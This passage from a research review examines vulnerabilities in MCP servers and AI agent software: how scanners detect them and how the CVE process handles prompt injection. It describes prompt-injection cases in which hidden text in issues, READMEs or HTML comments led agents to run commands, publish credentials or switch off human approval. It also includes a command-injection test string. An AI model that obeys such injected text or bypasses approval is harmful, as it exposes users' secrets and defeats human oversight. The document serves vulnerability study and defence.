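Command injection may account for most CVEs in MCP servers, but not in agent software as a whole, where it makes up far less than half of the flaws in the wider samples. Even for servers, the evidence is weaker than Shi et al.'s figure of 50.9% implies, because 18 of the 53 flaws in that sample came from issue trackers and only 35 were CVEs. Shi et al. don't list the types separately for each source, so the share among CVEs could be anywhere from 26% (nine of 35), if all 18 issue reports were command injections, to 77% (27 of 35), if none were. Kjoelen's 60% lies within that range, and would settle the question for MCP if someone could check it.

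**Taint-style flaws are the majority.** The data support this well for MCP servers. At least 25 of the 35 CVEs (71%) must be taint-style, even if all 18 issue reports are too. In the incomplete list from He et al., eight of 11 server flaws are taint-style. The label "remote code execution" adds little uncertainty here, because He et al. attribute all four flaws with that label to poor input validation.

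The claim is false for OpenClaw, where the five types make up about a fifth of the advisories. It is also doubtful for the mixed group of software that Shifat and colleagues studied, where the five types account for at most 36%. Adding cross-site scripting and deserialization raises that maximum only to about half.

**Tool code has more recorded flaws than model-facing text.** The best evidence comes from OpenClaw, because Suwansathit and colleagues sorted its flaws by location. Tool dispatch and the command policy had 146 advisories, and the context window had 11. Skills consist partly of instructions that the model reads, but even if all 28 advisories about plugins and skills were counted with the context window, tool code would have almost four times as many. More than half of the advisories belong to neither group because they concern the gateway and the messaging channels, which are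 ordinary code but not tool code.

The two MCP counts are weaker evidence on this question than they seem. Neither has a category for prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions, so any flaw in model-facing text could be counted only under a different category.

Some such flaws do receive CVEs under other names. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a method for auditing agents, lists several. In two of them, classed as code injection, an attacker hid instructions for the agent in comments, either in a README file (CVE-2026-81834) or in code that the agent retrieved (CVE-2026-81833). In a third, classed as SQL injection, an attacker supplied a coding standard that led an agent to write unsafe database queries (CVE-2026-10176). A tally by type would count all three as the same kind of mistake as an unquoted shell command.

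Shifat and colleagues tried to measure this overlap. They took a random sample of 100 advisories from the packages related to language models and had two people relabel each one using a list of ten risks specific to such software. Prompt injection applied to 18. The labels overlap heavily, and in ten of the 18 the software had also given the model too much power to act. The flaw in the `ui_tap` tool of ios-simulator-mcp is one of their examples of a path from a prompt through a tool to a command, although the fix changed only the tool's code. The 18% figure therefore measures how often an attacker could use prompt injection to reach a flaw, and the share of flaws that lie in model-facing text is probably smaller.

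Even a count by location has to make some arbitrary choices. Zhang and colleagues describe an OpenClaw advisory about the name of the agent's working folder. OpenClaw copied this name into the system prompt without cleaning it, so a folder with line breaks in its name could add what looked like new instructions. The mistake is in ordinary code, and a developer can fix it with one call to a function that removes such characters. But the attacker corrupts the prompt, and the attack can begin without any tool running.

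## How often do scans of tool code find these flaws?

CVE counts include only flaws that someone found and reported. To learn how common a flaw is, researchers scan many tools. They can search for risky functions, follow an argument through the code, call a tool with hostile values, or have an agent try to exploit the tool. The results depend heavily on the method. One scan found functions linked to command injection in a third of MCP implementations, while another confirmed only three command injections in 273 servers.

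### Searching for risky functions

The simplest scan searches source code for functions such as Python's `subprocess.run`. Kennedy reports that the security company Endor Labs looked for such functions in 2,614 MCP implementations. It found that 34% used functions related to command injection, 67% used functions related to code injection, and 6% used functions related to SQL injection, while 82% used file operations prone to path traversal.

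These figures measure exposure, not flaws. A search for `subprocess.run` finds both the original `lookup_host` and the repaired version, because both call it. It would also find a call in a build script that no tool uses.

Ananto and colleagues ran a similar search on 1,404 repositories and found functions that start programs in 31% of the Python projects and 33% of the JavaScript ones, close to Endor's figure. But they found functions that execute code in about 24%, far below Endor's 67%. The two teams probably searched for different functions. Some patterns are also very broad. The one for log injection, in which a value adds false lines to a log, matches any use of `print(` and appears in 85% of the Python projects.

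### Following an argument to a sink

Static taint analysis looks for paths from tainted data to sinks without running the code. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, describe a scanner that does this for Python. Suppose it examines the unsafe `lookup_host`:

```python
@tool
def lookup_host(host: str) -> str:
    command = "nslookup " + host
    result = subprocess.run(
        command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True
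    )
    return result.stdout
```

Agent Audit marks `host` as untrusted because it is a function argument. It then builds a graph of how values move through the function, in which `host` leads to `command`. Next it looks for protective steps along the way, such as `shlex.quote`. Finally it searches the graph for a path from an untrusted value to a sink, and finds one that ends at `subprocess.run`.

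In an agent framework, the label `@tool` marks a function that a model can call. The scanner Agent Audit gives findings in these functions a starting confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 elsewhere, and hides any finding below 0.30. It multiplies the confidence by 0.20 if the code has a protective step, so quoting the host would lower the confidence to 0.18 and hide the finding. But the scanner also counts `isinstance`, which checks a value's type, as protection. The value `example.com; echo INJECTED` passes a check that the host is a string, so a developer who added that check could silence the warning without fixing the flaw.

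Agent Audit follows values only within one function. If `lookup_host` passed the host to a second function that started the program, the scanner wouldn't connect the two. It might still report the second function, but only with the lower confidence.

Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 known flaws in a set that its developers assembled, and raised six false alarms. The general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11, with no false alarms. Much of this gap comes from flaws other than injection. Ten of the flaws are in MCP configuration files, which Semgrep doesn't analyse, and 12 are exposed passwords or keys, of which Semgrep found one. It found nine of the remaining 20.

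In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran several static analysers on 222 popular MCP servers written in Python. They found at least one weakness in 191 servers (86%) and 15,962 weaknesses in total, about 84 per flagged server. Missing authorization accounted for 30% of the findings, exposure of sensitive information for 16% and missing authentication for 15%. SQL injection, at 7%, was the only injection flaw among the five most common types.

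Kumar and colleagues didn't check by hand how many of these findings an attacker could exploit. An AI model drafted 54 of their search queries, and they revised each one until it ran without errors, but that doesn't show that the queries find the right code. A local server that needs no login can also count as missing an authentication check. The 86% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of servers that are vulnerable.

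### Turning a description into a test

Fuzzing runs a program with many unusual inputs and checks for failures. Most fuzzers check for crashes, but a tool that reads a private file usually returns normally. To recognise such a failure, a fuzzer needs information about the argument's purpose. ToFu, the program by Ananto and colleagues, takes this information from the description the developer wrote for the model.

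ToFu has 74 reusable checks. Each one sets out which arguments it applies to, which hostile values to try, what must not happen, and what evidence would show that it happened. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads a tool's description and schema, selects the relevant checks and specifies how the tool should respond to a hostile value, but it doesn't decide whether the tool has a flaw.

One of the tested tools, in the server webpage-screenshot-mcp, takes a picture of a web page. Its `url` argument has the description "The URL of the webpage to screenshot". The model selected eight checks for it. Shortened to two of them, its answer was:

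```json
{
  "selected_sanitizers": [
    "check_url_structure_and_parsing",
    "check_url_ssrf_ip_ranges"
  ],
  "rules": {
    "check_url_structure_and_parsing": {
      "on_trigger": "raise_exception"
    },
    "check_url_ssrf_ip_ranges": {
      "on_trigger": "raise_exception"
    }
  }
}
```

The first check allows only `http` and `https` addresses, and the second forbids private ones. The rule `raise_exception` requires the tool to return an error if a value fails the check. The model then wrote nine starting inputs, including addresses on the server's own machine and a `file:` address. The server checked only that the value was a valid URL, so the tool accepted the `file:` address, opened the file in its browser and returned a picture of the contents. This counted as a violation only because the description contained the word "webpage".

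For each tool, ToFu varies the starting inputs for 60 seconds, at about 45 calls per second, and keeps the variations that reach new parts of the code. In Python servers, it records sensitive operations, so it can compare the file a tool opened with the folder the tool was supposed to stay in. It can't do this inside JavaScript servers, so it mostly relies on the response and reports a possible bug if the tool returns success for a value it should have rejected.

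ToFu's results depend heavily on the selection of checks. Without that selection, ToFu found no path traversal or command injection, because those checks never ran. When every check ran on every tool, more than 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false.

Ananto and colleagues began with 13,875 records of MCP projects. After they removed duplicates, unpopular projects and those in other languages, 1,404 repositories with tools remained. They could install and start 482 of these servers, but only 273 had at least one tool that returned a successful result. Many of the others needed a password, an account or a database.

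ToFu reported 508 possible bugs in the 273 servers. The researchers rejected 103 after reproducing the calls and reading the code, and merged 152 duplicates. That left 253 bugs in 118 servers, or 43% of those tested.

| Type of bug | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output: the tool returns hostile text unchanged | 115 | 45% |
| Path traversal | 64 | 25% |
| Log injection | 58 | 23% |
| SSRF | 7 | 3% |
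| Data sent to an outside address | 5 | 2% |
| Operating-system command injection | 3 | 1% |
| Temporary file left behind | 1 | under 1% |

More than two thirds are reflected output or log injection, which are often minor. Reflected output causes direct harm mainly if a browser displays the text as part of a page. The path traversals are more serious, though a single server may contain several.

The fuzzing also caused one server to delete files outside its folder on the researchers' own machine, and another to start new processes without limit. Anyone who tests tools this way needs to isolate them first.

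### Having an agent deliver the value

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether an agent would make the dangerous call, which a fuzzer that calls tools directly can't show. The system uses CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis program, to find paths from tool arguments to sinks, and identifies which tool contains each path. A language model then writes a request, and an agent with access to a test copy of the server carries it out. A monitor inside the server records whether the argument's value reaches the sink.

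VIPER-MCP scores each attempt on whether the agent chose the right tool and how far the value got. A model then rewrites the request if the agent chose the wrong tool, or changes the value if the value failed. The system repeats this until the attack works or the attempts run out.

Agents often altered the hostile values. One replaced a strange project number with an ordinary one, and another escaped the quotation marks in a file name. VIPER-MCP needed five rounds to succeed in the first case and eight in the second. An agent's changes can therefore stop a first attempt without removing the flaw.

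Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories with VIPER-MCP and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, which had received 67 CVEs by publication. That is one flaw for every 376 repositories, which is a minimum because VIPER-MCP searches only for command injection, SSRF and path traversal, and counts a flaw only after starting the server and completing the attack.

In a test on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 without known flaws of this kind, VIPER-MCP missed ten of the vulnerable ones (7.7%) and raised no false alarms. The test favoured VIPER-MCP, because it had found the flaws in 67 of the vulnerable servers itself. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw it doesn't search for, such as SQL injection, so all ten must be among the other 63 servers, whose flaws other people had found. It missed 16% of those.

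The results also depend on the models. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and judging the attacks, the system succeeded on 83 to 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded on at most two, because the model usually refused.

Some attacks need several tools. An agent might search for a software fix, download it, save it as a file and run it, so anyone who controls the download controls what runs. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular agent applications containing 998 tools for such attacks. It confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the applications, and 302 of the flaws required more than one tool. Of the 365 flaws, 121 (33%) were command injection, 97 were SSRF and 79 were code injection.

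These numbers are hard to compare with ToFu's. ChainFuzzer found sinks in only 199 tools, so it must have counted some tools more than once. It records a command injection when a value the attacker can influence reaches a function that starts a program, and its published criteria don't exclude tools meant to run any command. In the example of the software fix, every tool works as intended.

### How many of the alarms are real?

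The most detailed evidence on false alarms comes from *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company TrendAI. They had an AI agent read the code of more than 19,000 MCP server repositories, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent, told to remove obvious mistakes, kept just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent with a different model, which kept 438. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed 93, or 4.1% of the sample.

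More than half of the 438 reports were irrelevant in context. In some, the agent warned that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database that the tool already let its users change. Another 17% concerned missing logins, which the researchers had told the agent to ignore.

SQL injection made up 26% of the 93 confirmed flaws, remote code execution 22.5% and path traversal 19%. The remote code execution flaws often came from command injection in tools built around well-known command-line programs.

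Oliveira and Fiser estimate that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6%, contain an exploitable flaw, but their calculation is faulty. They multiply the 4.1% by 19,000 repositories, when 4.1% is the share of reported flaws that were real, not the share of repositories that had one. They drew the sample from about 15,000 reports, and 4.1% of those is about 600 real flaws. These are in at most 600 repositories, or about 3%, because some repositories have several. The true number could still be higher, since the agents may have missed or wrongly discarded other flaws.

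They also report that 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws showed signs of AI-written code, such as emoji, decorative boxes and a large amount of error handling, compared with at least 20% of all repositories. This is weak evidence that AI-written code is less safe. The 20% is a deliberately low estimate, and the signs vary widely in frequency, with unused imports alone appearing in half of all repositories. Large projects also have more code in which both emoji and flaws can appear. Activity by an AI coding bot on GitHub, a more direct sign, was less common in the vulnerable repositories (3%) than in all repositories (8.3%).

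Sun and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of clean servers that a scanner flags. The Cisco MCP Scanner, which then relied mainly on tool descriptions, flagged 32 of the 130 clean servers (24.6%) and 35 of the 130 vulnerable ones. MCPSafetyScanner, in which AI agents probe a running server, flagged 56 clean servers and 47 vulnerable ones. Both programs also look for other problems, so some of these alarms may have been correct, but they were almost useless for finding injection flaws.

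Developers usually want to know what share of warnings are real, which also depends on how rare the flaw is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 servers are vulnerable. At the rates Sun and colleagues measured, the Cisco scanner would flag about 13 of them and 234 of the 950 clean ones, so only about 5% of the flagged servers would be vulnerable. The test used equal numbers of clean and vulnerable servers, which hides this problem.

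### Servers on the public internet

Most of these scans use source code from GitHub, which may differ from what companies and individuals run. *Exposed by Design* instead tested 414 servers that were reachable over the internet in July 2026. Its scanner sent test values to their tools and checked for signs of a flaw, such as an unusually long response or the test value in the reply.

The most common finding was weak authentication, on 380 servers (91.8%). These servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access after a login, though some of them required a fixed token or key. In the one round for which the study gives a count, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential.

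The scanner flagged 38 of the 414 servers (9%) for command injection, but this category also includes SQL injection, such as a confirmed case in a document search tool. Across all categories, 68 vulnerabilities passed a manual check and became security advisories. The study doesn't break these down by type or measure how often each test gives a false alarm.

The same search found 687 tools on public servers that appeared to offer shell access without a login. These results don't apply to local servers, which a scan of the internet can't reach. The set of public servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 found in one round, 193 were gone three days later.

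### Six scanners on the same 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the servers they had tested with ToFu, and the results differed widely.

| Analyser | What it does | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | calls tools with hostile values | 118 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | reviews each tool | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL | applies general security rules to the code | 95 | 56 |
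| ToolFuzz | has an agent use the tools and looks for errors | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, code analysis only | follows arguments to sinks | 48 | 36 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed by an agent | carries out the attack | 11 | 7 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | examines descriptions and compares them with the code | 46 | 23 |

At least one analyser flagged 206 of the 273 servers, about three quarters. The researchers confirmed only ToFu's findings by hand, so this figure isn't an estimate of how many servers are vulnerable.

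Much of the disagreement arises because the programs look for different things. CodeQL raised 59 alerts on a server for Google Workspace, where ToFu reported nothing. CodeQL's rules covered problems such as passwords in logs, which have little to do with tool arguments. The Cisco scanner raised 44 alerts on a server for Sitecore, a website management system. It flags words in tool names, such as "powershell", whether or not the code is safe.

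ToFu could hardly test these two servers. It called all 123 tools of the Sitecore server, but only one returned a successful result because the others needed a login. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged seven of the tools by reading the code, which needed no login. Of the servers that another analyser flagged but ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start, hung or rejected every input before their main code ran.

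The analysers report the same flaws more often when they examine the same argument. ToFu and VIPER-MCP both found a path traversal in memory-bank-mcp and a command injection in mcp-server-commands. But results can vary even between runs of the same analyser. Three identical runs of ToFu each reported about 430 possible bugs, of which only 342 appeared in all three.

### Why ToFu found so few command injections

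Command injection makes up about 1% of the bugs ToFu found, compared with 29% to 60% in the counts of disclosed MCP flaws. It makes up at most 22.5% of the flaws TrendAI confirmed, if all remote code execution is treated as command injection, and 33% of those ChainFuzzer found, though ChainFuzzer didn't look for path traversal.

Severity explains part of the gap. A researcher who can run commands on someone's machine has a good reason to request a CVE, but few people would request one for a false line in a log. Even if we exclude reflected output and log injection, though, command injection accounts for only three of the remaining 80 bugs, or 4%. Path traversal can also be serious enough for a CVE, yet ToFu found 21 path traversals for every command injection, while Shi and colleagues counted three command injections for every path traversal.

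ToFu is also poorly suited to finding some command injections. In JavaScript servers, its check for shell characters applies only to arguments whose names suggest a command. It would probably have missed the flaw in ios-simulator-mcp, where the dangerous argument was named `duration`. Path traversal is easier to check for, because developers usually give file arguments obvious names such as `path` or `file`.

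Other servers may have been excluded because they could not be run. A tool that controls a phone simulator, a cloud account or a design program often works only if that product is available. The command injections in ios-simulator-mcp, aws-mcp-server and Framelink were all in tools of this kind, and none of these servers is among the 273.

Similarly, SQL injection was the most common type of flaw in TrendAI's review of source code, but ToFu found none. The 273 servers include mysql-mcp-server, which has a recorded SQL injection flaw, but that flaw doesn't involve a tool call, and ToFu tests only tool calls.

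Developers may also have fixed some command injections before the scan. A CVE stays on record after the fix, but a scan finds only flaws that are still in the code. If researchers looked for command injection first and developers fixed what they reported, later scans would find less of it.

The contrast is much smaller when measured per server. ToFu's three command injections affect at most three of 273 servers, about 1%. For TrendAI, 22.5% of roughly 600 real flaws would be about 140 cases of remote code execution in 19,000 repositories, or 0.7%. The two scans differ far more on path traversal, where ToFu found 64 cases in 273 servers and TrendAI found about 115 in 19,000 repositories. Command injection is a small share of ToFu's flaws largely because ToFu counted so many others.

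This comparison is rough, because ToFu tested only servers that ran and had at least ten stars on GitHub. TrendAI was also stricter about what it counted. It confirmed 21 findings of remote code execution and set aside about 42 others as irrelevant in context, although it acknowledged that an attacker might still exploit some of those.

ToFu's 1% and the CVE counts could both be right. Command injection could affect only one MCP server in a hundred and still account for half of the CVEs if researchers look for it first and seldom report milder flaws.

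## Why do prompts and tool descriptions receive fewer CVEs and patches than tool code?

OpenClaw's security advisories concern its tool code far more often than its model's context window. Tool code may contain more flaws than prompts do, but researchers may also search it more thoroughly, and vendors and the CVE programme may not treat a flaw in a prompt as a vulnerability. Anyone who uses the public record to judge where the danger lies could therefore overlook unrecorded flaws that still leave users exposed.

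### What the CVE rules allow

The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability broadly, though the definition doesn't mention prompts. Besides exploitable weaknesses in a product, it covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An agent that sends a private file to a stranger because of a sentence in a bug report fits this wording. Numbering authorities may not base a decision solely on a product's use of AI. They should assign a CVE even if no fix exists or a careful review leaves them undecided.

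Other rules exclude many attacks through text. A developer may add a filter to detect injected instructions, knowing that it will miss some. Getting past this "inherently imperfect detection" is not normally a vulnerability, unless the filter is fundamentally ineffective or its code has a specific flaw. A new wording that gets past a working filter therefore usually doesn't count as a vulnerability.

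The CVE rules exclude deliberately malicious code, and an MCP server published with hidden instructions in a tool's description is closer to malware than to a faulty product. A vague description usually has no security impact by itself. The clearest remaining case is a legitimate project whose tool description an attacker has altered, and the rules leave the CVE Numbering Authority to decide whether to assign a CVE.

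NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. It compares a model to the database in an SQL injection attack. The database runs the query as designed, and the fault lies with the application that let an attacker write it. In NVIDIA's view, a model that follows a hostile prompt is also working as designed, and users would learn from a CVE only that the model shares a weakness with every other model. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for models whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned. The resulting hidden behaviour is specific to one identifiable model file, so users could check whether they have that file.

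This is a good reason not to assign CVEs to models, but it doesn't apply to prompts and tool descriptions, which belong to applications. NVIDIA itself blames an application that fails to detect or limit hostile input.

According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the CVE programme's AI working group presented a draft playbook in October 2025 to guide the authorities that assign CVEs on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive one. The group emphasised that most of these problems arise in applications rather than in models, which is also NVIDIA's position.

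### Attacks that work only sometimes

If a caller passes `example.com; echo INJECTED` to the unsafe `lookup_host`, the shell prints INJECTED every time. A maintainer can confirm the flaw in a minute and check the fix just as quickly.

An injected prompt may fail far more often than it works. OpenAI measured a 3.77% success rate for attacks hidden in outside text. At that rate, a reviewer who made ten independent attempts would have about a 68% chance of seeing only failures, since (1 − 0.0377)¹⁰ ≈ 0.68.

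Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI companies handle vulnerability reports and found that five excluded certain AI flaws, citing a lack of reproducibility. GitHub at first dismissed an attack on its Copilot agent as a known issue that it "could not reproduce", but later paid the researcher for it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

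A model update can also change the outcome even if the application stays the same. The official guidance for CWE-1427, the CWE class for prompt injection, is for developers to run each test several times and to test again with every new model (GCVE, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*).

However, the CVE rules require only reasonable evidence that a flaw exists, not an attack that always succeeds. Ordinary software also has intermittent flaws that receive CVEs. Some occur only when two operations happen in a particular order, and triggering them can take thousands of attempts.

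Part of a prompt-level flaw may be reproducible. Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, automatically loaded prompt templates from any project the user opened, and these could replace the agent's system prompt (CVE-2026-46580). Anyone can confirm that an affected version loads the templates, and only the model's response to them varies. Poor reproducibility is therefore mainly a problem for reports that consist of one successful prompt.

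### Who owns the flaw, and what would repair it?

`lookup_host` has a maintainer, who can fix it by changing a few lines. But an attack through a prompt may involve one company's model, another company's agent, a third party's MCP server and a web page that the attacker wrote. Piao and colleagues point out that a researcher may not know whom to tell, especially if an application doesn't disclose which model it uses.

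Context7, an MCP server that gives coding agents documentation for software libraries, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2026-75130). It passed custom instructions to AI agents without sanitizing them. An attacker could use these instructions to make a connected agent send out passwords and delete files on the user's machine. The flaw became public on 5 March 2026 but received a CVE only on 18 August, from the security company VulnCheck rather than Context7's developer. The CVE record lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected and doesn't list a fixed version.

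Even when a flaw has a clear owner, repairing it may achieve little. The security researcher Michael Bargury argues in mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that when a vendor blocks one prompt, another turns up, often on the same day, and users who hear the problem is fixed gain a false sense of security. In his view, the real danger is that an attacker who controls an agent can do whatever the agent can do. The vendor chooses how much power to give the agent, and Bargury argues that users need public demonstrations to judge that choice.

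Bargury would therefore treat hostile prompts like malware. Defenders share new malware publicly as soon as they can, and nobody reports each variant to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Bargury still wants researchers to disclose mistakes in an agent's architecture.

The comparison with malware works for individual prompts, and the CVE rule on imperfect detection leads to a similar result. But a researcher who finds a working prompt often can't tell whether it exposes a mistake in the architecture. The attack may have worked only because the agent had a secret key while reading untrusted text, which the developer can change. Reporting the prompt privately gives the developer time to do so. If the researcher publishes it immediately, attackers have a working prompt before users can restrict the agent.

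Bargury's claim that a replacement appears within a day may also be outdated for the most robust models, such as Claude Opus 5. But persistent AI attackers had some success against every model that Google DeepMind tested.

### How vendors handle reports

Of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Those policies accepted reports of prompt injection in ten of 14 mentions, jailbreaks in three of 11, and unauthorized data access in all nine. A researcher is therefore probably better off reporting that a prompt leaked customer data than reporting a jailbreak, even if the technique is the same.

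Seven vendors excluded some AI flaws because they considered them expected model behaviour, much as Anthropic does with MCP launch commands. Eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, and two said a direct patch is impossible. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The code editor Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but its developers patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. The study ends in August 2025, and policies have been changing quickly. At least twenty of the companies updated their policies on AI during 2024.

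A company can also accept a report and pay for it without telling its users. The Next Web describes three such cases, which the researcher Aonan Guan found in agents that work within GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects.

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes. Guan put instructions in the title of one, and the agent ran the commands and posted the output, including credentials, as a comment that anyone could read.
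- Google's Gemini CLI Action read an issue in which Guan had added a fake section of trusted content. It published its own access key.
- GitHub's Copilot agent followed instructions in an HTML comment, which people reading the issue on the website could not see.

Anthropic rated its flaw critical, with a score of 9.4, and paid Guan $100 in November 2025. It also added a warning to its documentation. GitHub paid $500 in March 2026, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so users of older versions would get no warning, as with OpenCode.

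The CVE rules don't call for withholding CVEs from flaws in prompts and tool descriptions. A numbering authority should publish a flaw and assign it a CVE if it could cause significant harm or if other people need to act. A vendor can't prevent a CVE for a public flaw by refusing one. If the responsible authority declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, another authority must assign the CVE.

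A similar flaw did receive a CVE. The developers of nnU-Net, a program for analysing images, used Claude in GitHub Actions to sort incoming bug reports. Their job put the title and text of every report straight into the prompt of an agent that could run commands and post comments. They published an advisory, and GitHub, as the numbering authority, issued CVE-2026-44246 in May 2026. Version 2.4.1 fixed the flaw. Hostile text on GitHub reached an overly powerful agent in much the same way in Guan's attacks. That this case has a CVE and the other three don't probably has more to do with the developers' decisions than with the type of flaw.

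### What researchers look for

A researcher who finds a command injection can expect a high severity score and public credit, and prompt-level flaws can bring both too. The one in Eclipse Theia scores 8.4, and its CVE names the person who found it. Bounties don't clearly favour tool code either. Piao and colleagues found 33 public bounty programmes with prices for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

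Severity scores depend on how the scoring system treats damage outside the faulty product. The Context7 flaw scores 9.0 under CVSS version 3.1 but only 6.4 under version 4.0, which rates harm to the vulnerable product separately from harm to other systems. All the damage from this flaw occurs on the machine of the developer whose agent reads Context7's output, not in Context7 itself. Many prompt-level flaws in MCP servers work this way, so version 4.0 could make them look less urgent.

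The availability of search tools probably matters more. For many years, researchers have had programs that trace data to a shell or a file, and they can now run them on thousands of repositories. VIPER-MCP alone led to 67 CVEs, while the whole CVE list had 19 records in the class for prompt injection in mid-October 2026.

Researchers have also begun to automate the search for prompt-level flaws. *AgentLens* tested five popular coding agents by placing hostile text in the files and messages they read during ordinary work. It confirmed 44 flaws of various types in about three hours and twenty minutes of running time, and 12 of them have received CVEs.

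Overloaded reviewers may also favour flaws in code. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum in July on how AI affects vulnerability discovery, where some participants described a tenfold or greater increase in reports. Several speakers asked researchers to include a demonstration, tests and a proposed patch. This is easy for a flaw like the one in `lookup_host`, but a researcher who has found a hostile prompt may have no patch to propose.

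### Does tool code simply contain more flaws?

CVE counts can't be used to answer this question, because they depend on all the choices described so far. Scans provide somewhat more independent evidence. TrendAI's sample suggests that about 3% of MCP server repositories have an exploitable flaw in their code, while ToFu found bugs, many of them minor, in 43% of the servers it could run.

For model-facing text, The Next Web cites a review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection. It also cites an audit of nearly 4,000 AI agent skills on the ClawHub marketplace, which found a security flaw in more than a third. These figures aren't directly comparable with the scans, because skills can include code as well as instructions, and models have become more robust since the review appeared in January 2026. But neither finding is evidence that prompts are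 safer than tools.

The CVE counting rules also make comparison difficult. An authority should assign separate CVEs to flaws that developers can fix independently, so one server with several carelessly written tools may receive several. When products are vulnerable because they rely on the same specification or on another product's function, each gets its own CVE if developers could have used that specification or function securely. Otherwise, they all share one.

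Developers can start a program securely, so a thousand servers that misuse a shell could receive a thousand CVEs. If Bargury is right that prompt injection can't be fixed, a thousand agents exposed to it might share a single CVE. The difference may not be this extreme, because an authority that isn't sure whether developers have a secure option should assign separate CVEs. Still, two weaknesses that affect the same number of products can receive very different numbers of CVEs.

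### Prompt-level flaws that did receive CVEs

The CWE system only recently gained a class for prompt injection, CWE-1427. According to CIRCL, it was proposed in June 2024 and added in version 4.16. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes an early example, CVE-2024-3303 (published in February 2025), which let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software projects.

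GCVE describes ten of the 19 records in detail. The scores below use CVSS 3.1, except the two for Theia, which use CVSS 4.0.

| Product and CVE | What went wrong | Score | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2026-96893 | a user could add text to an agent's instructions | 7.3 | 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-78379 | a prompt could switch off human approval for a tool that runs Python | 8.1 | 0.8.5 |
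| MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 | web content could lead the model to run any command | 8.8 | none named |
| Context7, CVE-2026-75130 | the server passed on hostile custom instructions | 9.0 | none named |
| Microsoft Edge for iOS, CVE-2026-70331 | details not public | 5.4 | 150.0.4078.50 |
| Eclipse Theia, CVE-2026-46580 | project files could replace the system prompt | 8.4 | 1.71.0 |
| Eclipse Theia, CVE-2026-44688 | file and folder names could act as instructions | 8.4 | 1.71.0 |
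| MCP Calculate Server, CVE-2026-44717 | `eval` ran a formula as code | 9.8 | 0.1.1 |
| nnU-Net, CVE-2026-44246 | bug reports went straight into a prompt | 7.2 | 2.4.1 |
| HCL AION, CVE-2026-21832 | injected text could add HTML to the output | 4.3 | none named |

The class includes different kinds of flaw. In the GitLab, Context7, Theia and nnU-Net cases, the mistake is in what the model reads. The calculator's flaw is in its tool code, and a developer can fix it without changing a prompt. Amazon's flaw is also mainly in code, because a second tool that runs other tools in batches could forward the setting that turned off human approval. None of the ten records mentions the wording of a tool description.

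Seven of the ten have a fixed version, so developers can sometimes repair prompt-level flaws like any others. Theia's developers could change which files the editor loads into a prompt, even though they couldn't make the model immune to hostile text.

Many similar flaws have labels other than CWE-1427. A remote attacker could inject instructions into an MCP server from Kong, which makes software for managing web services, and trigger unintended requests (CVE-2026-13341). The hostile text came from analytics data, as the title of OSV's *Prompt Injection and Credential Exposure via Untrusted Analytics Data* (2026) indicates. Kong assigned the CVE itself and fixed the flaw in version 1.0.0. *CVE-2026-13341* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), gives the flaw a score of 7.4 and lists it under CWE-20, a general class for poor input validation, so a search for CWE-1427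 would miss it.

The 12 CVEs from *AgentLens* include four for Aider, an open-source coding agent. One is the SQL injection through a hostile coding standard mentioned earlier. In another (CVE-2026-10175), classed as code injection, instructions in a README could influence the edits that one of Aider's models passed to another. In a third (CVE-2026-10177), classed as SSRF, a README supplied an internal address for Aider to request. In the fourth (CVE-2026-10174), a user's own request, with no hidden text, could make Aider skip a project's checks before saving changes.

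At least seven of the 12 CVEs involve hostile text that an agent reads in a file, a comment or a tool's reply, but none is classed as prompt injection. Labels differ even for the same attack. A hostile coding standard could also make the agent MetaGPT write unsafe database queries, and that CVE is classed as code injection (CVE-2026-19060).

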